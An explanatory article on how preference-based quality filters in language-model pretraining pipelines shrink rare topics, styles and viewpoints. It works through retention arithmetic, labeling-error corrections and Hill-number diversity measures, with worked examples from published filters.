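# Measuring What Preference-Based Filtering Removes from the Tails of Training Data

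## What quality filters prefer and what the tail of a dataset is

Quality filtering is the step in building a training dataset where developers score every item they have collected and discard the ones that score low. For language models, the items are mostly web pages, and most of those come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web. The model trains only on the items that are kept, so the choice of filter also determines which subjects, voices and opinions it learns from.

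Much of a raw crawl is not worth training on. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open dataset of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), lists stray page headers, ill-formed text, boilerplate and fragments too short to count as prose. Removing such material helps. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) trained models of two billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. Average benchmark accuracy rose from 57.2% on raw text to 58.9% after they removed duplicates, then to 59.5% after quality filtering. The gain may not hold at larger scales. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the unfiltered pool reached the lowest loss once the model and the training run were large enough.

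### How filters score an item

The simplest filters are hand-written rules that pass or fail a page based on limits for measures such as mean word length, the share of very common words, and repetition. *Dolma* used such rules to filter for quality, following earlier arguments against using a model for this. The rules reflect assumptions about what a proper page looks like, even though they seem neutral. Reflection, an AI company, tested a standard set on mathematics, code and science pages that it had curated by other means. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each field, presumably because equations and code fail tests designed for paragraphs.

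For GPT-3, OpenAI instead trained a simple classifier to tell trusted texts (a curated web collection, Wikipedia and books) from unfiltered Common Crawl, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains. A page's score is the classifier's estimate of how likely the page is to belong with the trusted texts. OpenAI kept a page if a random draw from a Pareto distribution exceeded one minus its score. A page with score *s* therefore had a (2 − *s*)^(−α) chance of surviving, with α set to 9. A page scoring 1 always survives, a page scoring 0.5 survives about one time in 38, and a page scoring 0 about one time in 512. OpenAI used a random draw so that some pages unlike the trusted texts would get in. *The Pile* (2021) copied the method with α set to 3, which raised the keep rate (the share of the whole dataset that survives) from about 6% to 24%.

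The best-known descendant of this classifier is DCLM-fasttext, which Li, Fang and colleagues introduced in *DataComp-LM* (2024). It works on single words and word pairs. Its positive examples are high-scoring posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and a set of instructions and answers called OpenHermes 2.5. Wettig, Lo and colleagues note in *Organize the Web* (2025) that this reference corpus consists mostly of GPT-4 conversations. The classifier's preference therefore comes from Reddit users' votes and GPT-4's way of answering. The choice of positive examples matters a great deal. Replacing them with Wikipedia, with everything else unchanged, lowered the average on Li and colleagues' core benchmarks from 41.0 to 35.7.

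What such a classifier measures is not quite resemblance to the trusted texts. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of trusted and crawled documents gives document *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*_trusted(*x*) / (*p*_trusted(*x*) + *p*_crawl(*x*)),

where each *p* is the probability of finding that document in the corresponding collection. A high score therefore goes to text that is common among the trusted documents relative to the crawl. Perplexity filters work differently. *CCNet* (2019) trains a small language model on Wikipedia in each language and scores a page by how well that model predicts its words. Unusual vocabulary costs a page points there, even if the page is excellent.

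More recent filters use a large language model to grade pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that the developers of FineWeb-Edu had Llama-3-70B grade 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, since running the large model over the whole web would cost too much. The filter keeps pages graded 3 or higher, which contain 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens. The grading prompt, reprinted with small changes in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), requires a page to introduce "key concepts relevant to school curricula" to earn the third point. Read literally, this requirement limits a careful page on a subject no school teaches to two points, so the filter discards it.

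The grades also depend on style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style while keeping the information the same. The mean FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar NVIDIA classifiers rose more. The rewrite alone moved about 5 to 7% of pages past the usual threshold of 3, depending on the classifier. It probably also cleaned up some messy text, so not all of the increase is bias, but scores based only on content would hardly have changed.

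Instead of grades, a developer can ask for comparisons. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, showed GPT-3.5 pairs of texts and asked which had the better writing style, more facts and trivia, more educational value, or the greater need for expertise. They collected 250,000 pairs per question and turned the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that text B beats text A is

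*P*(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_B − *s*_A)).

If B leads by one point, it wins about 73% of the time. Developers train the reward models behind chatbots in the same way, from human choices between two answers. A reward model can also filter data by scoring each example and keeping the best. Comparisons seem steadier than individual scores. On ten documents, GPT-3.5's pairwise choices had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the researchers' own ranking, compared with 0.61 for its scores out of ten.

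Image datasets also have quality filters. One uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns an image and its caption into two vectors, or lists of numbers. The filter keeps pairs whose vectors point in similar directions, which favors captions that describe images the way the captions in CLIP's training data did. An aesthetic filter predicts how people would rate an image's looks, so it reflects the taste of the people whose ratings it learned from.

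All of these are preference-based filters, which from here on means rules that keep the items a person, classifier or model scores highly. For example, *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality as a classifier's prediction of how useful a document is for training, and says that this is not a property of the document itself.

### Filters in use in 2026

Current pipelines combine several of these methods. Reflection's Beam model, released in November 2026, started from 100.8 trillion tokens of English web text. Removing near-duplicates left 47.0 trillion, rules left 14.9 trillion, and a classifier left 6.7 trillion. Reflection searched for candidate rules and ranked them by how much each raised the average score from a language-model judge per token removed, so the rules also tend to favour text the judge prefers. The classifier imitates another such judge, and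 Reflection kept the top nine of the classifier's twenty quality tiers.

Older classifiers are still in use. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from NVIDIA, uses an ensemble of them to sort web pages into quality buckets and trains on the upper ones. After training had begun, the team found that some translated advertisements and small talk had scored high. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reuses NVIDIA's buckets, repeating the best and excluding the large medium-quality pools. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) trains separate classifiers for 20 languages, with exam questions and chatbot conversations among the positive examples.

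These filters disagree about what makes a good page. Reflection measured how often each classifier ranked a good page above a bad one, using a small set of pages hand-picked to be difficult. DCLM-fasttext did so 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu 52%, where chance is 50%. Using difficult pages exaggerates the gap, but on an ordinary sample DCLM-fasttext still scored only 60% and FineWeb-Edu 66%.

### The tail, and three ways to be in it

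To describe what a filter removes, we have to sort the data into categories, which may be by topic, format, dialect, region or viewpoint. The tail is the many categories that each make up a very small share of the data. For example, in a sample of 200 billion tokens, Wettig, Lo and colleagues counted 18,500 websites with more than a thousand documents each, and 14.7 million with fewer.

*CCNet* uses "tail" differently. It splits the text in each language into thirds by perplexity and calls them head, middle and tail, so its tail is the worst-scoring third, even if the material in it is common.

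An item can be rare in at least three ways. For example, a clear, encyclopedic article about a parasite of one species of stingless bee covers a rare concept. A beekeeper's diary of an ordinary summer, written in Scots, has a rare style. An essay in standard English arguing that people have no right to take honey from bees expresses a rare viewpoint. One filter can treat the three differently. A classifier that favors Wikipedia's style may well keep the article and drop the diary. Whether it keeps the essay depends on whether the trusted texts contain much argument, and if the essay is dropped, a count of topics or dialects would not reveal the loss.

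### From retention to shares

A filter scores each page on its own, regardless of how many similar pages exist. Xie's *What is data quality?* gives the extreme case. If the best-scoring page on the web has a million copies, choosing the top million pages yields only copies of that page. The mix of pages in the filtered dataset is a by-product of scoring pages individually, and simple arithmetic describes it.

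Take a dataset of *N* items in which category *i* has share *p*. Call the fraction of the category's items that survive its retention, *r*, and call the overall keep rate *k*. The category starts with *Np* items and ends with *Npr*, while the whole dataset ends with *Nk*. Dividing one by the other gives

new share = *Npr* / *Nk* = *p* × (*r* / *k*).

A category's relative retention is *r*/*k*, the fraction of the category that survives divided by the overall keep rate. The category's share of the data grows if this ratio is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. For FineWeb-Edu, Wettig, Lo and colleagues kept about 30 billion of 200 billion tokens, a keep rate of 15%. Science and technology went from 4.1% of the corpus to 15.8%, a relative retention of 3.8, so about 58% of it survived. Entertainment went from 8.1% to 1.6%, so about 3% of it survived.

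Relative retentions, weighted by the old shares, always average 1, so if one category's share grows, another's must shrink. No category's share can grow by more than a factor of 1/*k*, which is about 6.7 here. Relative retentions multiply across successive filters, so a category with a relative retention of 0.7 at each of three stages ends with about a third of its original share. The formula still holds when developers repeat their favorite pages, as Reflection does, if *r* is the average number of times the category's items appear in training and *k* is the same average over the whole dataset.

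### Why strict thresholds hit low scorers hardest

A small difference in average score can produce a large difference in retention. Suppose a main group's scores are normally distributed, and a smaller group's scores follow the same distribution shifted down by half a standard deviation. The groups overlap heavily, with about 31% of the smaller group scoring above the main group's average. The table shows the effect of applying one cut-off to both groups. Its last column assumes that the smaller group began as 5% of the data.

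| Main group keeps | Lower group keeps | Lower group's retention relative to main group's | Lower group's new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.9% | 62% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 37% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 0.24% | 24% | 1.2% |

The gap between the groups is the same in every row, and only the cut-off changes. At a score of *t* standard deviations above the main group's mean, the lower group's curve is e^(−*t*/2 − 1/8) times as high as the main group's. This ratio is 0.88 at the mean and 0.28 at the cut-off for the top 1%, and it keeps falling at higher scores. The middle row is close to ordinary practice, since Li and colleagues keep the top 10% and found that keeping 15% or 20% gave worse benchmark results.

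This result depends on the two curves having the same width. If the lower group's scores spread one and a half times as widely, the filter keeps 74% as large a fraction of it as of the main group at the loosest cut-off, but about three times as large a fraction at the strictest, because more of its items have very low or very high scores. Predicting how much of a group the filter will keep therefore requires knowing the upper end of its score distribution, not just its average.

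The selection rule also matters. *QuRating* draws documents at random with probability proportional to e^(*s*/τ), where a higher "temperature" τ makes the draw more even. At τ = 2, the value that gave its models the most consistent results across tasks, the lower group's keep rate in the equal-width example would be about 78% of the main group's. This ratio barely depends on the overall keep rate, as long as the sample is a small part of the pool.

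### Rare items do not always score low

In this calculation, the lower group's share of the data falls because it scores low, and it would fall whether the group started at 5% or 50%. Only audits of real filters can determine whether rare groups tend to score low.

Quality filters can favor rare content. Under Nait Saada and colleagues' formula, if the classifier uses only topic, a topic that makes up 0.1% of the crawl and 0.4% of the trusted texts scores 0.8, while one that makes up 20% of the crawl and 5% of the trusted texts scores 0.2. In Wettig, Lo and colleagues' data, software documentation is 0.6% of the corpus, and its share grows 2.7-fold under FineWeb-Edu and 2.8-fold under DCLM-fasttext. Legal notices are equally rare, but their share falls to a third or less of its original size under both filters. Personal blogs, the most common format at 22.9%, shrink under one filter and grow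 slightly under the other. A developer can also favor rare content deliberately. The *QuRating* prompt on facts includes an instruction to prefer "obscure trivia over more common knowledge".

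## Choosing the categories to count

Every diversity measure starts from a list of categories and their shares, so two auditors who sort the same pages differently can disagree about the same filter. Suppose a filter drops every personal diary and keeps a tenth of everything else, and diaries are equally common in every topic. An auditor who counts topics will find no change in their shares, but one who counts formats will find that diaries have disappeared.

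Auditors have six main options. They can use a designed taxonomy, which is a list of categories that someone writes in advance, or clusters, which are groups that an algorithm finds in the data. They can also sort pages by web address, by what authors say about themselves, by keywords, or by attributes that a model guesses, such as dialect or gender. The table shows when each option would reveal the loss of the three rare pages about bees described earlier.

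| Categories | Article on a bee parasite (concept) | Beekeeper's diary in Scots (style) | Essay against taking honey (viewpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed taxonomy | If it has a topic that narrow | If it lists formats or dialects | If it lists positions on the question |
| Clusters | If there are enough of them | Poorly | Uncertain |
| Web addresses | If the whole site goes | If the whole site goes | If the whole site goes |
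| Self-descriptions | Rarely | If the author mentions Scotland | If the author mentions the cause |
| Keywords | If the parasite's name is on the list | If Scots words are on the list | Poorly, since both sides use the same words |
| Guessed attributes | No | If a model can recognize Scots | If a model can recognize the position |

### How WebOrganizer sorts a page

WebOrganizer, the taxonomy that Wettig and colleagues built for *Organize the Web*, is an example of a designed list. The team reviewed existing web directories and drafted two lists, one of topics and one of formats, which cover a page's style, purpose and origin. They then had Llama-3.1-405B, a large language model from Meta, sort sample pages, and revised the definitions after reading its answers. The model had trouble separating comment sections from discussion forums, for instance, so the team merged them into one format.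 The final lists have 24 topics and 24 formats.

To label a page, the large model received the text, the address, five worked examples and the 24 category descriptions, and it returned a probability for each category. The descriptions were in random order, in case the model favored certain positions in a list. The team then trained a small classifier, with 140 million parameters, to reproduce the large model's output, as the FineWeb-Edu developers had done. They trained it first on a million labels from a much smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one.

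On held-out pages, the small classifier assigned the same topic as the large model 93.5% of the time overall and 87.1% of the time for the topic with the lowest agreement. For formats, the figures were 91.8% and 80.5%. The two rounds of training helped the weakest categories most. With one round, agreement on the worst format was only 74.1%.

These figures cover only pages where the large model gave one category a probability above 75%, which leaves out 14% of pages for topic and 21% for format. The omitted pages probably include those that fit no category neatly, and a filter may well treat such pages differently from the rest. The figures also measure agreement with the large model, not with people. Reshuffling the descriptions and examples changed the large model's answer on 2 to 3% of the pages it had classified confidently.

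### Clusters follow topic more than style

A designed list contains only the categories its designers thought of. Clustering seems to avoid this problem because nobody has to define the groups beforehand. An embedding model turns each page into a vector, placing similar pages close together. An algorithm called k-means then divides the vectors into a chosen number of groups, each around a central point.

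But the embedding model determines which pages count as similar. Wettig and colleagues made 24 clusters from their corpus and compared them with their two lists using normalized mutual information:

NMI(*X*, *Y*) = 2 *I*(*X*; *Y*) / (*H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*)).

Here *H* measures how uncertain a page's label is, and *I* measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once the other label is known. The score is 0 if the two sets of labels are unrelated and 1 if they duplicate each other. The clusters scored 0.46 against topic and 0.13 against format. Topic and format score about 0.10 against each other, so knowing a page's cluster helps predict its format hardly more than knowing its topic does. Using 576 clusters instead of 24 changed the scores by no more than 0.03. A filter could therefore remove most personal writing on every subject and leave each cluster's share of the data nearly unchanged.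 The team tested only one embedding model, and one trained to recognize style might do better.

Clustering can also hide the tail before counting begins. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) divided websites into 50 clusters based on the words in their "About" pages, using a version of k-means that keeps the clusters similar in size. The clusters give a useful overview, but none can be rare if each holds around 2% of the sites. Some are also hard to interpret, such as the one whose most typical words are "com" and "www".

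A taxonomy of styles is a safer way to detect a loss of style. *Register Always Matters* (2025) uses one from corpus linguistics to train small language models on one register, or genre, at a time. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) labels its pages with 25 registers in nine groups, using a classifier trained on hand-labeled pages. The classifier gives each label a confidence score, and users choose the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.4, how-to pages make up 1.8% of the English data and informative descriptions 27.1%. A different cut-off would give different shares, so an audit has to use the same one before and after filtering.

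### Coarse categories cannot show the tail

Wettig and colleagues wanted each category to have a reasonable presence in the corpus, so they merged the rare ones. Mining, agriculture and manufacturing all fall under "Industrial", and mathematics falls under "Science & Technology". This suits their goal of finding a better mix of training data, but it hides the rare subjects. By the count in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset of 23.6 billion labeled web pages, mathematics is about 0.5% of the crawl. If its share of Wettig and colleagues' corpus is similar, it makes up about an eighth of Science & Technology (4.1% of the corpus). A filter could remove all the mathematics and double the rest of Science & Technology, and the topic's share would still grow to about 7%.

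At the other extreme, sorting the same corpus by web domain gives the 14.7 million small websites mentioned earlier. These do form a tail, and the labels are exact because reading a page's address requires no classifier. However, a domain is a source rather than a subject or a style. If a filter removes one small site about stingless bees and keeps another, the domain count falls even though the subject survives. The count also combines all of a site's subdomains, so a blogging service with thousands of authors can appear as a single category.

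Addresses are also a weak guide to where a page comes from, because a website's server can be anywhere. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, looked up where websites in an image dataset were hosted and found a country for 95.7% of them, mostly the United States.

A taxonomy with several levels offers a compromise. *Essential-Web v1.0* uses a public-domain relative of the Dewey Decimal System, in which a page can fall under science, then mathematics, then algebra. To test the labels, the developers compared those of a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when labelers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree:

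κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On a random sample, agreement between labelers (kappa) was 0.88 for the broadest level of categories, 0.81 for the second and 0.64 for the third. The test was lenient, since each labeler could give two labels and one match counted as agreement. Finer categories come closer to isolating the tail, but their labels are less reliable.

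Crossing two lists also gives finer categories. WebOrganizer's 24 topics and 24 formats make 576 pairs, enough to separate personal blogs about farming from product pages about farming. Errors accumulate here too, and if the classifiers' mistakes are independent, both labels are right on about 86% of the high-confidence pages. *Essential-Web v1.0* labels each page in twelve ways and contains 14.1 million different combinations of main labels, and some of the rare combinations must be mistakes.

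### Categories of people

Topics and formats do not show who wrote a page. To learn about authors, Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "About" page, where authors describe themselves. They trained a model to pick out the roles people claim, such as designer or mother. It found at least one role on 77.7% of individuals' sites, and 780 roles appeared at least a thousand times. Software that recognizes place names assigned a country to 63.2% of all the sites, compared with 10.4% for national web endings such as ".uk". In a hand check, 91.0% of the country labels were correct.

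Self-descriptions are useful because the author chose the category. But they cover only people who write an "About" page, and about three-quarters of the sites belong to organizations. The team did not study race or gender because fewer pages state them and guessing could mismeasure them.

Keyword searches are simple and anyone can repeat them. Hong and colleagues searched image captions for words that name social groups, then read samples of the results. "White" and "black" overwhelmingly described clothing, so they left both words out of the analysis. Even a correct match shows only that a text mentions a group, and the text's author may not belong to it.

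When authors say nothing about themselves, researchers can use a model to infer their group. Hong and colleagues labeled faces by race by comparing them with photographs of 597 people who had stated their own race and gender. They gave each face the most common label among its nearest matches. The method was right on 90.6% of 160 test photographs, but on only 65.0% of those showing Latino women. It is also partly circular, because the matches come from CLIP, the model whose filter the researchers were auditing. A face that CLIP represents badly may therefore get both a wrong label and a low score. Hong and colleagues accept this and read the labels as a record of how CLIP groups faces. They also tried a dialect classifier trained on Twitter posts, but found its output on captions hard to interpret.

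### How labeling errors hide a loss

A small error rate can swamp a rare category. Suppose a category makes up 0.1% of the data. The classifier finds every true case, but it also wrongly adds 1% of everything else. The measured share is then

0.1% + 1% × 99.9% = 1.099%,

and only one in eleven of the pages with this label belongs there. Now suppose a filter cuts the category's true share by 90%, to 0.01%. The measured share becomes

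0.01% + 1% × 99.99% = 1.0099%.

The auditor measures a fall of about 8% when the real fall was 90%, even though this classifier labels 99% of all pages correctly and misses none that belong to the category.

A classifier can be wrong about most of the texts it flags, even when it assigns them a high probability. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to look for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It labeled between 0.0009% and 0.18% of documents, depending on the dataset. Native speakers checked some of the texts and found features of the dialect in 44.7% of those with a probability of 50 to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those with a probability of 90% or more. A stricter cut-off would therefore have increased the share of false matches. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

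Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, needs two error rates. Let *a* be the fraction of true cases that the classifier finds and *f* the fraction of everything else that it wrongly adds. If the true share is *p*, the measured share is

*m* = *ap* + *f*(1 − *p*).

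Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*a* − *f*).

In the example, *a* is 1 and *f* is 0.01, and the formula recovers 0.1% before filtering and 0.01% after.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain when the estimator fails. If *a* equals *f*, the classifier does no better than chance and the measured share carries no information. If *m* is below *f*, the formula gives a negative share, so either at least one of the error rates is wrong for the data or random variation has made *m* too low. Negative shares are easy to get when a category is rare. If the auditor in the example believes that *f* is 0.9%, the corrected shares are 0.20% and 0.11%, a fall of 45%. If the auditor believes it is 1.05%, they are 0.05% and a negative number. Some analysts raise negative results to zero, as *From Alarms to Probabilities*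 does in a study of abnormal machine vibration. Here, that would make the filter appear to have removed the whole category.

Measuring *f* precisely enough requires checking many examples. Edwards and colleagues describe 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, of whom 5.3% tested positive. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. In the filtering example, an auditor would have to check about a million pages outside the category to reduce the standard error of *f* to 0.01 percentage points, and that error would still be as large as the category's share after filtering.

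The formula also requires error rates that hold for the data in question, and filtering can change them. Suppose the false matches are mostly junk, like the lists of search terms. A quality filter might lower *f* from 1% to 0.1% while leaving the category's true share at 0.1%. The measured share would still fall by 82%. Auditors therefore need separate error rates for the filtered and unfiltered data.

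Checking only the pages that the classifier has put in the category usually takes less work. The true share equals the measured share times the fraction of those pages that belong there, divided by *a*. In the original example, a random sample of 2,000 of them would contain about 182 real cases before filtering and about 20 after, enough to reveal a fall of roughly 90%. This assumes that the classifier finds the same fraction of true cases in both datasets. Auditors can test that with pages whose category they already know. *Essential-Web v1.0*, for example, checked its mathematics label against 42 hand-picked mathematics websites and found that the label caught 98% of their pages.

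### Fixing the categories before looking at the results

An auditor who chooses categories after seeing the results can make almost any filter look harmful or harmless. The following rules limit that freedom.

1. Decide which kind of loss matters, and choose categories that can show it. For social categories, Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Data*, point to a framework for setting out a measure's assumptions, purpose and validity.

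2. Define the categories on the unfiltered data, and label both datasets with the same classifier and cut-off. The same goes for cluster centers. If an auditor clusters the filtered data afresh, k-means will again produce as many clusters as it is told to, and a lost subject will leave no gap.

3. Label with a different model from the one that filters. Otherwise the two may share the same blind spots.

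4. Do not use categories that people cannot agree on. The native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study agreed well on whether a text had features of the dialect (a kappa of 0.75), but no better than chance on whether it was stereotyped (−0.02).

5. Make the categories as fine as the labels allow. If a category's share is not well above the classifier's false-positive rate, check its pages by hand or merge it with a neighbor and accept that the tail is out of sight at that point.

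6. Count the pages that fit nowhere as a category of their own, and report its share before and after filtering.

7. Write down in advance which categories to test. With 780 roles and the usual 5% threshold for significance, about 39 will seem to gain or lose by chance alone. If an unexpected category stands out, test it again on a fresh sample.

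## Counting effective categories before and after filtering

After fixing the categories and labeling both datasets, an auditor has two lists of each category's share of the data, one from before the filter and one from after. A reader can compare lists of two dozen categories line by line, but lists of thousands need a summary. Ecologists face the same task when they survey a forest twice. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) recounts that their measures multiplied until one ecologist declared species diversity "a nonconcept". Agreement has since grown around Hill numbers, a family of measures that the ecologist Mark Hill introduced in 1973. In AI research, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) uses a Hill number to measure the variety of claims that language models make, and *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image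 Generation* (2026) applies Hill numbers to AI-generated images of places.

### From shares to an effective number

A Hill number is the number of equally common categories that would be as diverse as the real, uneven ones. For this reason it also goes by the name "effective number". *Quasispecies Fitness Partition to Characterize the Molecular Status of a Viral Population*, a study of the variants of a virus inside one patient, gives a short derivation. Raise each category's share *p* to a power *q* and add up the results. If there were *D* equally common categories, each would have a share of 1/*D*, and the sum would be

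*D* × (1/*D*)^*q* = *D*^(1 − *q*).

Setting this equal to the real sum and solving for *D* gives the Hill number of order *q*:

*D* = (Σ *p*^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*)).

A larger *q* gives rare categories less weight, because a high power shrinks a small share far more than a large one. Auditors mostly use four orders.

At order 0, every share above zero becomes 1, so the sum simply counts the categories. This is richness.

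The exponent 1/(1 − *q*) is undefined at order 1, so we take the limit as *q* approaches 1. Taking logarithms gives ln *D* = ln(Σ *p*^*q*) / (1 − *q*). The numerator and denominator both approach zero, so the limit is the ratio of their derivatives, which is −Σ *p* ln *p*. This is the Shannon entropy, so the order-1 number is e raised to the entropy (or 2 raised to it, if the entropy is in bits). *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* points out that this number is the perplexity.

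The Hill number of order 2 is 1 divided by Σ *p*², the chance that two items drawn at random belong to the same category. Ecologists call it the inverse Simpson index, and political scientists use it to count the "effective number of parties" in a parliament.

As *q* approaches infinity, the largest share dominates the sum, and the formula approaches the Berger–Parker index, which is 1 divided by the largest share.

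The effective number of categories can depend heavily on the order chosen. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, gives the example of the great apes, which include eight species, though 99.99% of individuals are human. Richness is 8, but the effective number at orders 1, 2 and infinity is almost exactly 1.

This is a serious problem for the tail of a dataset. Suppose 20 equally common categories make up 99% of the data, 1,000 equally rare ones share the last 1%, and a filter removes all the rare ones and nothing else.

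| Order | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,020 | 20 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 57.9 | 20 | 65% |
| 1 | 22.0 | 20 | 9% |
| 2 | 20.4 | 20 | 2% |
| Infinity | 20.2 | 20 | 1% |

The filter has removed the whole tail, but an auditor who reports only order 2 will record a 2% loss. Order 0, or richness, reflects the removal, but it ignores how many pages each category keeps, so it does not change if the filter leaves a single page in each rare category. It also depends heavily on how many pages the auditor labels, since a small sample misses categories that are still there. An order between 0 and 1 is a reasonable compromise, although published audits seldom report one.

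### Why entropy percentages mislead

Many papers report only the entropy, which does not generally double when diversity does. Suppose two datasets are the same size, have no categories in common, and have identical lists of shares. Merging them should double the diversity, and it does double the Hill number. The merge halves every share and doubles the number of shares, so the sum of powers is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)^*q* = 2^(1 − *q*). Raising this to the power 1/(1 − *q*) gives a factor of exactly 2.

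Ecologists call this doubling property the replication principle. Leinster proves that only the Hill numbers satisfy both this principle and five further conditions. *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity* (2026), which uses them to measure how many genetic variants contribute to a trait, shows that two other reasonable-looking measures violate the principle.

Entropy fails it too. In the merger above, entropy rises by one bit, whatever its starting value. Losing half the variety therefore lowers entropy by 50% if it started at 2 bits, but by only 10% if it started at 10. Van Dam (2019) explains in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* that entropy measures uncertainty about which category a random item belongs to. It becomes a measure of diversity only after it is converted to an effective number.

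Leinster adapts an example from the ecologist Lou Jost to show how entropy can mislead as a measure of diversity. An oil company plans work that will destroy all wildlife on half of a group of 16 islands. The islands are equal in size, share no species, and have an effective number of 4 species each, so the group's effective number will fall by half, from 64 to 32. Lawyers on both sides use entropy instead and reach contradictory conclusions, although their arithmetic is correct. The company's lawyers divide the entropy of the surviving islands, log 32, by that of the whole group, log 64, and claim that 83% of the diversity will survive. The islands to be destroyed also have an entropy of log 32, so the environmentalists' lawyers claim that the work will destroy 83% of the diversity.

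### A worked example with two filters

Wettig and colleagues published a table of their 24 topics' shares in the raw corpus and after filtering separately with FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext, each of which kept about 15% of the corpus. The table also gives each topic's relative retention.

| Topic | Raw share (%) | FineWeb-Edu share (%) | Relative retention | DCLM-fasttext share (%) | Relative retention |
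|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| Finance & Business | 7.5 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| Sports & Fitness | 7.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 2.2 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Home & Hobbies | 5.9 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Education & Jobs | 5.5 | 8.7 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| Literature | 4.9 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
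| Social Life | 4.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Religion | 4.8 | 8.1 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| Science & Technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| Food & Dining | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Travel | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Crime & Law | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Games | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Transportation | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Software | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
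| Art & Design | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Fashion & Beauty | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| History | 2.3 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Software Development | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Hardware | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Industrial | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Adult content | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Because of rounding, the raw shares add up to 99.9%, so the first step is to divide each by that total. Entertainment becomes 0.0811, for example. For order 2, square the shares and add them:

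0.0811² + 0.0791² + … + 0.0110² = 0.0520.

The effective number of order 2 is 1/0.0520, or 19.2. Order 1 uses the negative sum of each share times its natural logarithm. Entertainment contributes 0.0811 × 2.512 = 0.204 to this sum, and all 24 topics together give 3.056, so the effective number is e^3.056, or 21.2. For order infinity, the effective number is the reciprocal of the largest share, 1/0.0811, or 12.3.

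The squares in the FineWeb-Edu column add up to 0.0850 and the entropy is 2.726, so the effective numbers are 11.8 and 15.3. The next table shows the same calculation for the other filter and for the 24 formats.

| Categories | Order | Raw corpus | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 1 | 21.2 | 15.3 | 18.9 |
| Topics | 2 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 16.0 |
| Topics | Infinity | 12.3 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
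| Formats | 1 | 14.5 | 13.7 | 12.8 |
| Formats | 2 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 8.6 |
| Formats | Infinity | 4.4 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

FineWeb-Edu lowers the effective number of topics by 28% at order 1 and 39% at order 2, while DCLM-fasttext lowers it by 11% and 17%. FineWeb-Edu is the narrower filter at every order from 1 up. Richness is not very informative here because every topic is still plainly present after both filters, except adult content, which rounds to zero under FineWeb-Edu.

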